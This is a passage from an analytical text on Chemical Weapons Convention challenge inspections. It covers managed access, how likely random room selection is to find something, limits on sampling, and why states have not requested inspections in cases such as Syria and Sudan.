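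An ambiguous report like the one on Chamberlain could easily leave the Council short of the usual 28 votes needed either to act against D.I.R.E. or to find that the United States had abused its right. The case would then end without a ruling, though every member would have the same factual report.

### Protection against abuse

A state could request an inspection to embarrass a rival, interrupt its industry or collect secrets. Article IX requires members to refrain from unfounded requests and take care to avoid abuse, and it limits every inspection to establishing facts about a possible violation. The requesting state must also provide supporting information, which the Council can check, but this is a weak barrier because there is no standard of proof. The workshop participants wanted a low barrier, and thought a request should contain enough to justify an investigation but could fall far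 short of a watertight case.

Other rules make inspections less useful for spying. The Director-General cannot appoint nationals of the requesting or inspected state to the team. Inspectors must begin, where possible, with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable. They may not seek or record information that is clearly unrelated to the suspected violation, and must discard any they collect by mistake.

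The observer is a greater risk, because he works for the requesting state and the Convention's confidentiality rules do not bind him. The host may refuse to accept him, but the final report must mention the refusal. In a British practice inspection, the person playing the observer had a list of intelligence to collect, and the hosts confined him to a small room. This protected the site's secrets, but he called a press conference and accused the hosts of hiding essential information, which made them look guilty.

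During the Council's review in the scenario, D.I.R.E.'s deputy foreign minister argues that the inspectors found no credible evidence, so the request must have been frivolous and abusive. He wants the United States to pay all his government's expenses and lost profits, plus punitive damages for the bad publicity.

His argument confuses the result of the inspection with the reasons for requesting it. A government can have good grounds for suspicion and still be wrong, and the American evidence, though thin, pointed to a particular site and a particular activity. The Convention does not mention punitive damages. If the Council finds abuse, the Convention only requires it to examine whether the requesting state should bear "any of the financial implications" of the inspection. These might include some of D.I.R.E.'s expenses, but the wording leaves unclear whether they include lost profits.

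The Council needs 28 votes to find abuse after an inspection, three fewer than it needs to stop one beforehand, and by the time of the later vote its members have the inspectors' report as well as the original request. A government that misuses the procedure can therefore expect to get its inspection and still face a finding of abuse. For a wealthy country, any bill for the inspection would probably matter less than having two thirds of the Council formally find that it abused the procedure.

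## What inspectors can learn when access is restricted

D.I.R.E. could invoke managed access to keep the Chamberlain inspectors out of most of a laboratory and away from the drums. Managed access is a set of negotiated limits on what inspectors may see, intended to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. Other governments would then have to judge how much they can still learn from a restricted inspection.

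### What the host may withhold

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* contains the text of Part X, where paragraphs 38 to 52 set out the rules. The host must let the team in, but the two sides negotiate how much of each building the inspectors see. They also negotiate what the inspectors do there, including sampling, and whether the host's own staff will do some of the work. The host may propose changes to the inspection plan at any stage to protect something sensitive, and the team must consider them. Among other measures, the host may:

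- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover sensitive displays, stores and equipment;
- log off computers and turn off data displays;
- limit chemical analysis to whether a sample contains chemicals on the Convention's lists, or their breakdown products;
- ask the inspectors to select a set number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms and objects inside a sensitive building;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

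The host must allow "the greatest degree of access" that its constitutional rules on property and searches permit. It may take the measures it needs to protect national security, but it may not use national security or its constitutional rules to hide a violation.

Masahiko Asada, a Japanese professor of international law, examines the constitutional exception in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). International law does not normally let a state use its constitution to justify breaking a treaty, but this treaty makes an exception. Its effect depends on national law. American officials would seek a warrant, while Japan punishes an owner's refusal with a fine. Asada thinks Japan's approach leaves a greater chance that an inspection will not take place.

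A host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to answer the suspicion in another way. It must make the same effort to show that each object, building, container or vehicle it has covered or closed has nothing to do with the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway. Tucker describes a similar arrangement for a pilot plant, where a company tests a new process on a small scale. One inspector walks through and checks for prohibited weapons or activities while the rest of the team waits at the door.

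The host must make "every reasonable effort", but nobody at the site can rule on whether it has done so. The team can only argue, then describe in its report what the host offered. At some declared sites, a written agreement between the OPCW and the host already settles many of the terms of access, and inspectors can move freely within them. Undeclared sites have no such agreement, so the team has to negotiate access after it arrives.

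### Five rooms out of fifteen

The team asked to see the Chamberlain research laboratory on Tuesday 9 July. Officials said that the three-storey building housed confidential work for government agencies and offered random selective access, in which inspectors choose a fixed number of rooms at random. The team could enter five of the 15 rooms, drawn by room number. The five were empty and dimly lit, and had fume hoods, which are ventilated cabinets for handling dangerous substances. On the way out, the team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area down a central hallway and asked to see it. The officials refused because the draw had not included it.

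The chance that such a draw finds something depends on how many rooms hold it. Let *N* be the number of rooms, *k* the number with something prohibited inside, and *n* the number that the inspectors enter. C(*a*, *b*) is the number of different ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The chance of entering at least one prohibited room is

*1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)*

The fraction divides the number of draws that contain only innocent rooms by the number of possible draws, which gives the chance of missing every prohibited room. Inspectors can draw five rooms from 15 in 3,003 ways. If one room is prohibited, 2,002 of those draws miss it, so the chance of finding it is one third. If three are prohibited, 792 draws miss all of them, so the chance of finding at least one is about 74 per cent.

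The method is therefore weak against a violation that fits into one room. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding a single prohibited room, inspectors would have to enter 14 of the 15. The method works much better against a large stockpile. If a military depot has 100 identical bunkers and 20 of them hold chemical shells, inspectors who open ten at random have about a 90 per cent chance of finding shells, and the host can keep the other 90 closed.

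The workshop participants made the same distinction without calculating probabilities. They thought the method most effective for buildings that look alike from outside and serve the same purpose, such as storage bunkers. They also thought it useful in nuclear weapons plants, where seeing every room would reveal too much about the manufacturing process. Some thought it was probably the wrong method for the Chamberlain laboratory, even though the team had agreed to it. Several would have had the inspectors walk through the whole building with the doors open before choosing five rooms to examine closely. If the walk had shown that eight rooms were ordinary offices, for instance, the inspectors could have drawn five from the remaining seven, raising their chance of finding a single prohibited room among those seven from 33 to 71 per cent. The host would have had to let the inspectors glance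 into every room, but it could have covered sensitive equipment first.

D.I.R.E. also applied a stricter rule than the Convention's by having rooms drawn at random. Under the Convention, inspectors select buildings "of their choice", and the same principle extends to the inside of a sensitive building. Neither side can steer a random draw, which a host worried about spying may value, but it prevents inspectors from using what they notice. If the team had insisted on choosing its own rooms and kept one choice in reserve, it could have used that choice on the guarded area.

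### What a clean result is worth

Finding nothing in five rooms should reduce suspicion, and the formula from O'Neill's work on ambiguous evidence can be used to calculate by how much. If one room is used for prohibited activity, inspectors are two thirds as likely to find nothing as they would be in an innocent building. An analyst who put the chance of a violation in the laboratory at 20 per cent before the visit should therefore lower it to about 14 per cent afterwards. If the suspected violation would have occupied three rooms, the estimate should fall to about 6 per cent.

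These figures apply only if nobody moved anything beforehand, but at Chamberlain the host learned the location a week before the laboratory visit. The last column of the table shows the figures if the analyst gives a guilty host an even chance of clearing every prohibited room in time.

| Prohibited rooms out of 15 | Chance that five random rooms include one | Suspicion after a clean result, starting from 20% | The same, if a guilty host had an even chance of clearing the rooms first |
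|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 14% | 17% |
| 2 | 57% | 10% | 15% |
| 3 | 74% | 6% | 14% |

Given that much doubt about removal, a clean result is weak evidence against even a three-room violation. The calculation assumes that the inspectors would recognise a prohibited room, although an empty room with a fume hood might have been used for almost any kind of chemistry. It also assumes that the 15 room numbers covered the whole building. If the guarded area had no number, it could not have been drawn.

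The analyst should also take the refusal into account. Suppose guilty governments would be twice as likely as innocent ones to refuse to let inspectors see the guarded area. The 14 per cent probability that remained after the five clean rooms would then rise to 25 per cent, higher than before the inspectors entered the building. The factor of two is only an illustration, and an analyst who knew the host guarded all its military laboratories this way would use a smaller one.

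The workshop participants thought a violator would almost certainly keep inspectors away from anything conclusive, such as filled chemical munitions, because refusing to cooperate would do it less political damage than a proven violation. In Tucker's words, the most that inspectors can realistically expect is a "whiff of cordite". The participants therefore advised the requesting state to explain at the outset that it wanted to clarify a concern, and that failing to find proof would not mean the other country was complying.

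### Samples and the software that hides results

Chemical traces can partly make up for the time the host has to remove evidence. Asada cites arms control experts who believe that modern instruments could detect traces of a chemical weapon in the vessel where it was made, even after extensive cleaning. If they are right, he argues, the five days or so of warning matter less than whether the host lets inspectors reach the vessel.

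But the inspectors can test very few places. The OPCW estimated five to seven samples per inspection, made up of two soil samples or surface wipes, two or three liquids, and one or two samples of wastewater. The inspectors' main instrument, a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, separates a mixture into its compounds and identifies each by the masses of its fragments. Inspectors need four to six hours to unpack, calibrate and test it, and must chemically convert some compounds before it can detect them. They could save time by using the plant's own equipment, but could not trust the results unless they controlled the whole process. Chamberlain has about 50 structures, so most would go untested.

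The OPCW also requires its inspectors to use "blinding" software, which hides part of the analysis to protect commercial secrets. The software has five levels, and the inspectors and the host negotiate which to use. At the highest level, the chemist learns only whether the sample contains a chemical from Schedule 1, the Convention's list of the most dangerous agents and their close precursors, not which chemical it is or how closely it matches the reference data. The chemist also cannot tell whether the machine is working properly. If the team later needs more detail, it cannot easily change the level and has to bring in a second machine.

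The software also leaves out any chemical not on the Convention's lists. The substance that poisoned Alexei Navalny was not listed, so a blinded instrument would presumably not have reported it. Inspectors who suspected a new agent would have to send the sample to an outside laboratory. In another chapter of Thakur and Haru, the Australian chemist Robert Mathews notes that the OPCW's scientific advisers had recommended adding some unlisted chemicals that could be used in warfare to the OPCW's database.

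The workshop participants suggested letting the host's officials watch the whole analysis instead of blinding the results. This would show the host that the inspectors were looking only for relevant chemicals, and the inspectors would have the complete data. But the inspectors would also see whatever else was in the sample, and a company with a secret process might not think that watching the analysis made up for this.

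D.I.R.E. offered wastewater in place of the drums and insisted on blinding software even for that. The samples were clean, but the treatment plant also handles waste from other chemical works in the area, which would dilute anything from Chamberlain and make a trace hard to attribute. The clean result is weak evidence about the works as a whole and no evidence about what was in the drums.

If the host refused samples, the team's mandate called for a better substitute, equipment that examines a container without opening it, such as the X-ray set the inspectors had brought. They could also have checked the drums against purchase orders, invoices and production logs, which can show whether a plant bought ingredients that its declared products do not need. Such records are harder to remove than the contents of a room because suppliers and customers may hold copies.

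### What trial inspections have tested

No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, so the evidence about managed access comes from exercises. By 2002, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had held trial challenge inspections, some with OPCW staff taking part.

John Walker of the British Foreign Office presented the lessons of the British trials at the 2002 workshop. Britain held the trials at government sites, largely to work out how to protect national security and intelligence secrets during inspections. The most important finding was that a host that prepares the site carefully can provide some form of access to any building, however sensitive. This weakens a government's case for closing a building completely, as D.I.R.E. did with the guarded area.

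Hosts also learned from the trials to be open wherever they had no secret to protect, because inspectors were then more likely to believe them about the rest. A host that did not know an answer was better off finding out than giving a partial or wrong one. Inspectors became suspicious when hosts seemed too helpful, and felt they were being led. Walker advised inspectors to look for anomalies, follow paper trails and seek independent evidence for whatever the host told them. He also warned them not to let the mission become centred on their equipment.

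These lessons are more about protecting secrets than about finding violations. Walker's list does not include how often a British team found something the hosts had deliberately hidden, and one would need to know that to judge whether "some form of access" is enough. The hosts and inspectors in a trial also share an interest in making the procedure work. The national trials used teams of about ten, a third the size of the team at Chamberlain, so they did not test how a large team would divide its time among dozens of buildings or watch the gates while it searched.

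The OPCW has since practised parts of the work. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2022), the pandemic disrupted field exercises planned for 2021. In February 2022, eight OPCW analytical chemists set up and ran the mobile laboratory in field-like conditions in the Netherlands. In April, seven inspectors practised reconnaissance and sampling, including from chemical-filled munitions, at a Dutch munitions museum.

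Full exercises were harder to arrange. The OPCW's 2023 *Update* reported that shortages of money and staff, and competing missions, were still affecting its plans. Many experienced inspectors were also about to reach the seven-year employment limit, and fewer candidates had worked with chemical weapons. The 2024 *Update* reported that the OPCW had held no exercises that year but planned table-top ones, which participants work through on paper, for the end of 2024. It also listed another practice with the mobile laboratory, so "no exercises" presumably means none that rehearsed a whole mission.

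In December 2024, according to the 2025 *Update*, 16 people attended a workshop on the practical aspects of challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use, and ten practised with the mobile laboratory in the Czech Republic. In May 2025, thirteen inspectors worked through complex scenarios for both kinds of mission in Slovakia, using real chemical agents. They practised reconnaissance, sampling and recording who had handled each sample. The OPCW had also begun rehiring former inspectors, and said this had noticeably improved its work.

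This training addresses some of the weaknesses that the 2002 workshop identified, especially in sampling. Bargaining over access has had less attention. Britain sponsored a negotiation course with role-playing for 18 inspectors in April 2025, but none of the four updates lists a full rehearsal in which a member state played a host determined to restrict access. The OPCW held a mock inspection with Malaysia at a working plant, but it was for routine industry inspections, according to Indian Chemical News.

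### Whether managed access serves both sides

Asada treats managed access as a reasonable compromise. Unlimited access would be best for detecting violations, but states would not accept inspections that left their business and military secrets unprotected. No verification system is certain to catch everything, and officials often judge one by whether it can detect a militarily significant violation early enough for a response. In the American debate over the Convention, one proposed threshold for significance was one ton of chemical agent, and the negotiators in Geneva reportedly had a similar amount in mind.

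Managed access does fairly well by that test. Making a tonne of nerve agent takes reaction vessels, ingredients, storage and waste disposal, and a host would struggle to conceal all of these without leaving obvious questions unanswered. Asada himself doubts that the test is still adequate, because terrorists could do harm with far less than a tonne. He also notes that the Convention's definition of a chemical weapon has no minimum quantity.

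The workshop participants were less favourable to managed access. They thought people often wrongly describe it as a cure for the conflict between secrecy and verification, when only the inspected state asks for it and the inspectors gain little or nothing. They added that a host can use a particular technique only if the inspectors agree to it. But this protects the team less than it seems to, because the 84-hour inspection period keeps running while the two sides argue. A team that rejects an offer of five rooms may spend half a day negotiating and see none.

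Inspectors can gain more than the criticism claims, though it is right about the bargaining. Without managed access, a government with a secret laboratory would have to either open it completely or refuse entry, and innocent governments would often refuse. Other governments could then learn very little from a refusal. Managed access lets an innocent host respond without opening the site completely. D.I.R.E. could have covered its equipment and let one inspector look into the guarded area from the doorway, but it offered no substitute for the visit, and the wastewater it did offer could not answer a question about drums. The inspectors can put both facts in their report, which would carry more weight if it also recorded the alternatives the team proposed and the host's reason for rejecting each one.

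## Why no state has requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection

As far as public documents show, no government has requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997. The OPCW reported in July 2025 that no member had requested an investigation of alleged use either, which is a separate procedure for members that say they have been attacked or threatened with chemical weapons. Press accounts of the OPCW's annual conference in November 2026 mention requests for clarification but none for an inspection.

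Governments have accused Iran, the United States, Syria and Sudan, among others, of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in each case any member state could have requested a challenge inspection.

### Four accusations

According to Greengarden's student article in a national security law journal, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the United States claimed in 2000 that Iran was still making chemical weapons and held "several thousand metric tons" of them. Iran denied the claim, and the United States did not request a challenge inspection.

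Cuba accused the United States of violating the Convention at the US base at Guantanamo Bay. The base stands on Cuban soil, but Article IX covers any place under a member's "jurisdiction or control", so Cuba could have requested an inspection there. Tucker reports that this accusation was also unresolved in 2002 but does not say what Cuba alleged or why it went no further.

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack on its own population and an American threat of air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and by June 2014 the OPCW had shipped the last of them abroad. On 7 April 2018 a gas cylinder hit a residential building in Douma, a town rebels still held, and killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons.

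Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead. His main example is the Barzah research centre outside Damascus, which 76 of the missiles hit. OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah twice in 2017 under a special decision of the Executive Council and found nothing suspicious on the second visit. Greengarden reasons that if the allies knew enough to bomb Barzah, they knew enough to name it in a request. A challenge inspection would have added an American observer, monitored exits and more thorough sampling.

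The timetable weakens this argument. In the fictional Chamberlain case, about 141 hours pass between the request and the inspectors' entry. At that pace, a request on 8 April would have got inspectors into Barzah on the day of the missile strikes, and their final report would have been due in mid-May. An inspection would also have covered only Barzah, although the allies suspected two other sites. But the Pentagon acknowledged that even after the strikes, Syria had probably kept some ability to use chemical weapons.

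The accusation against Sudan concerns the civil war that began in April 2023 between the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio determined in April 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, and that sanctions followed. Sudan denied the charge and set up a national committee to investigate it. In July 2026 the American delegation told the Executive Council that such a committee could not replace independent verification, and demanded that Sudan give inspectors immediate and unrestricted access. The United States made this demand to Sudan directly, although the Convention entitled it to a challenge inspection that Sudan could not lawfully refuse.

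An inspection could fill gaps in the public evidence on Sudan. The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026) describes a report by former OPCW officials, who interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi. Two described a military aircraft over the Al-Jaili oil refinery in September 2024, barrel-like objects and strange odours, after which about 20 workers had trouble breathing. The former officials found credible evidence that people had been exposed to toxic chemicals, but did not identify the chemicals or conclude that anyone had used them as weapons. The *Washington Post*, which published documents about a suspected weapons programme, said that proof would require access to sites, witnesses and physical evidence.

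### Risks to the state that asks

Tucker suggested that Washington may have dropped the Iranian case because a request might have exposed its intelligence sources. This is plausible but conjectural. The United States may also have lacked a specific site to inspect, since an estimate of Iran's total stock would not have identified one.

Secrecy explains less in the Syrian case. Greengarden points out that a requesting state could have cited thousands of phone videos of gas attacks without exposing any source. Such videos do not show where a government makes its weapons, but the allies identified three sites by bombing them. A request would have revealed little more than the strikes did.

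In the Sudanese case, secrecy may have mattered more. In March 2026, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the organisation had received no "sufficiently substantiated request" for further action and had no authority to act on its own initiative. The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026) reports that the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, in November called it "disappointing" that the Secretariat still had no detailed information. She urged members to share evidence, in confidence if necessary. The United States may have held back to protect its sources. But by then newspapers had published photographs, videos and messages about the alleged programme, so a government could have based a request largely on public material.

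A government may also fear that the accused state will retaliate by requesting an inspection of its own. Greengarden suggests that several states could make the first request jointly, so that no single one attracts the retaliation. He also expects the Council to block a retaliatory request as frivolous. That expectation is probably too optimistic, because the rule that makes the first request hard to block also protects the second. If Syria had requested an inspection in the United States, ten Council members who sympathised with Syria or abstained could have prevented the Council from blocking it.

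Managed access would have limited the harm from retaliation. Fear of retaliation also cannot explain why all 193 members have held back, since many have few military secrets. Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that a state can request an inspection even if the violation does not affect it. However, governments with few secrets usually also lack the satellites and intercepts they would need to know where to look.

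The fear that an inspection will find nothing has better support. Greengarden quotes Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official, who warned that if an OPCW team found nothing in Syria, Russia would use the result to discredit the organisation. She was speaking about investigations of alleged attacks, but a challenge inspection carries the same danger.

Inspectors did not see every area of the Barzah centre on their first visit in 2017, so their results were weak evidence that it was innocent. Yet after the air strikes, Greengarden cited the clean inspections as a reason to doubt that Barzah had been a proper target. An inspection in Sudan would face a further difficulty, because the allegations mainly concern chlorine, which has many civilian uses. Inspectors who found chlorine in a warehouse would have to establish what the army had meant to do with it, and Sudan could present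 an inconclusive report as an acquittal.

### Time to clean up

At Chamberlain the host had about five days between learning the location and admitting the inspectors. Greengarden thinks exit monitoring would have kept Syria from moving weapons out of Barzah undetected, but a host can start clearing a site before the monitoring begins.

Even so, the special inspections gave Syria more time than the five days' warning it would have had under a challenge inspection. On 19 January 2017 the OPCW told Syria that inspectors would visit Barzah on 29 January. Two days before the team was due to set out, Syria asked for a postponement on security grounds, and the inspectors did not get in until 25 February.

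How much those days help a violator depends partly on the chemical. Chlorine disperses quickly and leaves little behind, but nerve and mustard agents can last much longer. A forensic team found traces of sarin and mustard gas in a Kurdish village more than four years after Iraqi aircraft bombed it.

Syria has provided more evidence since Bashar al-Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024. Fernando Arias, then Director-General, described the preceding period as "11 years of obstruction" in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(c)* (2025). The new government let inspectors in, and between March 2025 and March 2026 they visited 20 locations. They interviewed experts from the old programme and collected about 6,000 documents. In January 2026 Syrian officials handed over more than 50,000 further pages.

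A sample taken at one undeclared location in August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products. Samples from another, which inspectors visited that November, showed signs of nerve agents. These findings support the experts Asada cites, who say traces are hard to remove completely. In August 2026, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the old government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

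Whole weapons are easier to remove than traces, and they can disappear even when the host is cooperating. In August 2025, former Syrian experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The Secretariat asked the Syrian authorities to leave the cylinders in place until the area was safe to visit. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. The authorities said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders, and Syria opened an investigation.

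Time to clean up therefore makes an inspection less likely to find weapons, but not pointless. In 2018, the larger obstacle would probably have been not knowing where to look. The OPCW now thinks more than 100 locations may have been involved in the Syrian programme, and inspectors learned about the cylinders from people who had worked in it. A challenge inspection team would have had no such help from Assad's officials. Without witnesses or documents, a state might have had to request many inspections to find what cooperation has since revealed.

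Cooperation has limits too. By March 2026 the OPCW had resolved only seven of the 26 problems it had identified in Syria's declarations. Some sites are also dangerous to enter. In Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), a representative of the HALO Trust, a mine-clearance charity, warned that unexploded munitions probably littered storage sites bombed during the war. Bombing a suspected site can therefore make it harder to inspect.

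### Allies, prior consultation and the burden of going first

A powerful ally of the accused state cannot easily stop a request. Greengarden lists twelve members of the 2018 Council that would probably have supported an inspection in Syria, among them the United States, Britain and France. If those three had made a joint request, they could not have voted on it, leaving at most 38 voting members. Stopping the inspection required 31 votes, so the other nine supporters would have been enough to keep Russia from blocking it.

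Russia could have protected Syria after an inspection by vetoing measures in the UN Security Council. But it could not fully protect Syria within the OPCW, whose members suspended some of Syria's rights in April 2021 and restored them only on 9 July 2026 (Abdulghany 2026, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). Greengarden sees a greater danger in Syria refusing to admit the inspectors, which he thinks would damage the procedure for the future.

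Sudan appears to have less protection. In November 2026 it lost its place among Africa's members of the Executive Council, effective May 2027. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) treats this as a setback, but Rwanda lost its place at the same time, so the change may partly reflect ordinary rotation. Until May, Sudan could take part in the Council's work but could not vote on a request against itself. Powerful allies also do not explain the Cuban case, where the accused state was itself a great power, though the Convention would not have let it vote.

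Governments also disagree about whether a state must consult before requesting an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must first exhaust every other procedure. The European Union replied that Article IX urges consultation "without prejudice" to the right to request an inspection. It also pointed out that an earlier draft said states "shall" try to resolve doubts first, and that negotiators changed this to "should, whenever possible". The European reading is much stronger, because the other would let a suspected state delay an inspection by prolonging the talks. Bertha also calls challenge inspection a last resort, but because it is so intrusive.

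This disagreement may influence governments even if it does not bind them. In January 2002 John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, complained that some members portrayed the procedure as "an abuse of political power". The members questioning Sudan have begun with clarification, as a cautious government would. But the argument explains little about why no state requested an inspection in Syria in 2018, because the OPCW had by then spent four years questioning Syria's declarations.

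States may hesitate to request the first challenge inspection because it would attract unusual attention. Tucker expected it to set the tone for later ones and to influence inspections under nuclear and biological weapons agreements. If conducted poorly, it could weaken the Convention. Bertha adds that expectations rise the longer states wait. This explanation is weakest for the accusation against Iran, made when the Convention was only about three years old, and becomes stronger each year the procedure goes unused.

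Practical gaps give governments another reason to worry about being the first to request an inspection. The OPCW reported that, as of May 2025, 51 of its 193 members had not named the airports or ports where inspectors could enter. Twenty had given no usable visa information, and 107 had not provided radio frequencies for inspection teams. The Secretariat warned that such gaps could seriously slow a challenge inspection. But they can be filled case by case and would hardly deter a government that badly wanted an inspection.

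### The easier instruments

Governments have had other ways to investigate or punish suspected violations. The table compares them with the two procedures that nobody has used.

| Procedure | Who starts it | What it examines | Whether it names those responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | Any member | A site in the accused state | No; the Council judges the facts |
| Investigation of alleged use | A member that says it has been attacked or threatened | Areas that the attack could have affected | No |
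| Fact-Finding Mission | The OPCW, for Syria | Reported attacks | No |
| Investigation and Identification Team | The OPCW, under a 2018 decision on Syria | Attacks that investigators think happened or probably happened | Yes, on "reasonable grounds" |
| Technical assistance visit | A state that wants help | Samples and other evidence in that state | No |
| National attribution | Any government | Its own evidence | Yes, by its own standard |

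The OPCW created the Fact-Finding Mission in 2014 to establish whether reported attacks in Syria had involved toxic chemicals. An investigation of alleged use would have required a request from the attacked state, and Assad's government would not have requested one into its own conduct. After the attack in Douma, the mission left for Syria within five days, but explosives, other security risks and a hostile crowd kept it out of the town until almost a week after it arrived. In March 2019 it concluded that the attackers had used a chemical containing reactive chlorine. It examined the site of the attack but not the places where Syria might have made or stored weapons.

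A challenge inspection would not normally establish who ordered or carried out an attack, even if it found weapons. In June 2018 the members instructed the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, and the Secretariat gave the task to the Investigation and Identification Team. In its fifth report, published in January 2026, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder in an attack on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people. The investigation took almost two years, and the new Syrian government helped by providing access and documents.

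The team's mandate covers only Syria. The 2018 decision endorsed the idea of identifying attackers everywhere, but Arias told the Council that members would have to decide separately on any other country. Ukraine has therefore received narrower help. OPCW staff have made three technical assistance visits at its request. They found CS, a riot-control gas that the Convention bans as a method of warfare, in samples from the battlefield, but did not name the side that had used it.

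Ukraine then produced its own report blaming Russia. The British government said in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* that the OPCW Secretariat had confirmed that the report's methods met its standards. Britain still wanted the OPCW to identify the perpetrators independently. Outside review can thus give national investigations some credibility, but governments still value a finding by someone who is not a party to the dispute.

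Technical assistance visits suit cases where the evidence is in the victim's country or in a country treating the victim, as after the Salisbury attack and Navalny's poisoning in 2020. They require cooperation only from the state that requests them. A challenge inspection would have required Britain or Germany to name a suspicious site in Russia, and inspectors there might have found nothing linked to the poisonings. Requests for technical assistance can also stall. Russia asked for a visit in July 2025, and the Secretariat was still discussing legal and technical questions with Russia in March 2026.

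National attribution gives the accusing government the most control. The American determination on Sudan triggered sanctions under American law, including limits on aid, arms sales and exports. No international body had to approve the finding, and Washington did not have to show the OPCW its evidence. But other governments may remain unconvinced. In November 2026, a year and a half after the American announcement, Britain still said chemical weapons use in Sudan would be a grave threat "if substantiated", and asked Sudan to finish its own investigation. allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026), a report from Sudan's state news agency, says the national committee had begun measures to verify the allegations.

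The availability of these alternatives fits the Syrian and Sudanese cases best, and helps explain why no state has yet accepted the risks of requesting a challenge inspection. Fear that inspectors would find nothing is also a convincing explanation, because a requesting state can lose politically even if its suspicion is correct. The need to protect intelligence probably mattered in the Iranian case and may still matter in the Sudanese one. The risk of retaliation, the time available for a clean-up and the stakes of making the first request also discourage states, but none of these seems decisive alone. Powerful allies and the argument about prior consultation are weaker explanations, since neither can legally stop a request. The evidence on Cuba is too thin to choose between these explanations, and Cuba may simply have wanted to make the accusation.

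### Whether the threat of inspection deters

The absence of requests could also be a sign of success. Governments that expect inspectors to arrive at short notice may decide not to make chemical weapons, which would leave no violation to investigate. Tucker describes challenge inspections as a safety net meant to detect secret weapons and so deter governments from making them, and Bolton called them a deterrent to would-be violators.

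The threat of a challenge inspection did not deter Assad's government, which used chemical weapons after joining the Convention and kept weapons it had not declared. It is harder to tell whether the threat deterred other governments, because one that gave up a secret programme for fear of inspectors would look the same from outside as one that never wanted chemical weapons. Export controls, routine inspections and the weapons' limited military value could also have kept governments from cheating.

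O'Neill's formula shows why the lack of requests is poor evidence that the threat of inspection deters violations. Suppose the chance of seeing no requests is 90 per cent if the threat deters violations, and also 90 per cent if it does not, because governments are reluctant to ask. The evidence is then equally likely either way, so *L* is 1 and an analyst should not change the estimate.

The four accusations are more informative because they show what governments do once they suspect a violation. If each accusation had carried an even chance of leading to an inspection request, independently of the others, the chance that none would do so would have been one in 16. The decisions were not independent, because the United States made three of the accusations. Still, the pattern suggests reluctance to request inspections more than a lack of suspicion.

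This reluctance weakens whatever deterrence the procedure provides. A government tempted to cheat has to consider how likely a request is, how likely inspectors are to establish a violation, and how much it would then suffer. If it puts the chance of a request at one in 50 instead of one in two, the expected penalty falls by a factor of 25. Some officials and analysts were already warning in 2002 that the procedure would lose its deterrent value if nobody used it.

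Better evidence would have to come from inside governments that considered violating the Convention. The Syrian papers now with the OPCW might show whether Assad's officials worried about a challenge inspection or prepared for one. But Assad's government did violate the Convention, so its papers could not show how many others had decided against doing so.

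## On-request inspections under other treaties, used and unused

Governments that have never requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection have regularly used similar rights under other agreements. Since 1987, European states have sent officers to check for large military exercises on one another's territory. Every year, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends nuclear inspectors to places outside their routine schedule, often at a day's notice, but it has almost never used its stronger right, the special inspection. The table compares these rights with those under the nuclear test ban and the biological weapons treaty.

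| Right | Who may ask | Who decides | Notice | Can the host refuse? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Document inspection (1986) | A state that doubts another's compliance | The requesting state | 36 hours | Only if its yearly quota is full or in an emergency | At least 18 |
| Vienna Document inspection (since 1994) | Any participating state, without alleging doubt | The requesting state | 36 hours to 5 days (1999 version) | As above | Routine, up to the quota |
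| IAEA complementary access | IAEA staff | IAEA staff | 24 hours, or 2 hours during a visit to the same site | No, but it can limit what inspectors see | Dozens of visits a year |
| IAEA special inspection | IAEA staff | The IAEA and the host; the IAEA's Board can insist | None fixed | Not if the Board calls access essential and urgent | Romania 1992; North Korea refused in 1993 |
| Test-ban on-site inspection | Any member | 30 of 51 Council members must approve | Team arrives within 6 days of the request | No, but it can limit what inspectors see | None; treaty not in force |
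| Biological weapons consultative meeting | Any member | No vote needed | About two months in practice | No inspection involved | Cuba 1997; Russia 2022 |
| Biological weapons complaint | Any member | UN Security Council | None fixed | Members must cooperate if the Council investigates | Russia 2022; Council declined to investigate |
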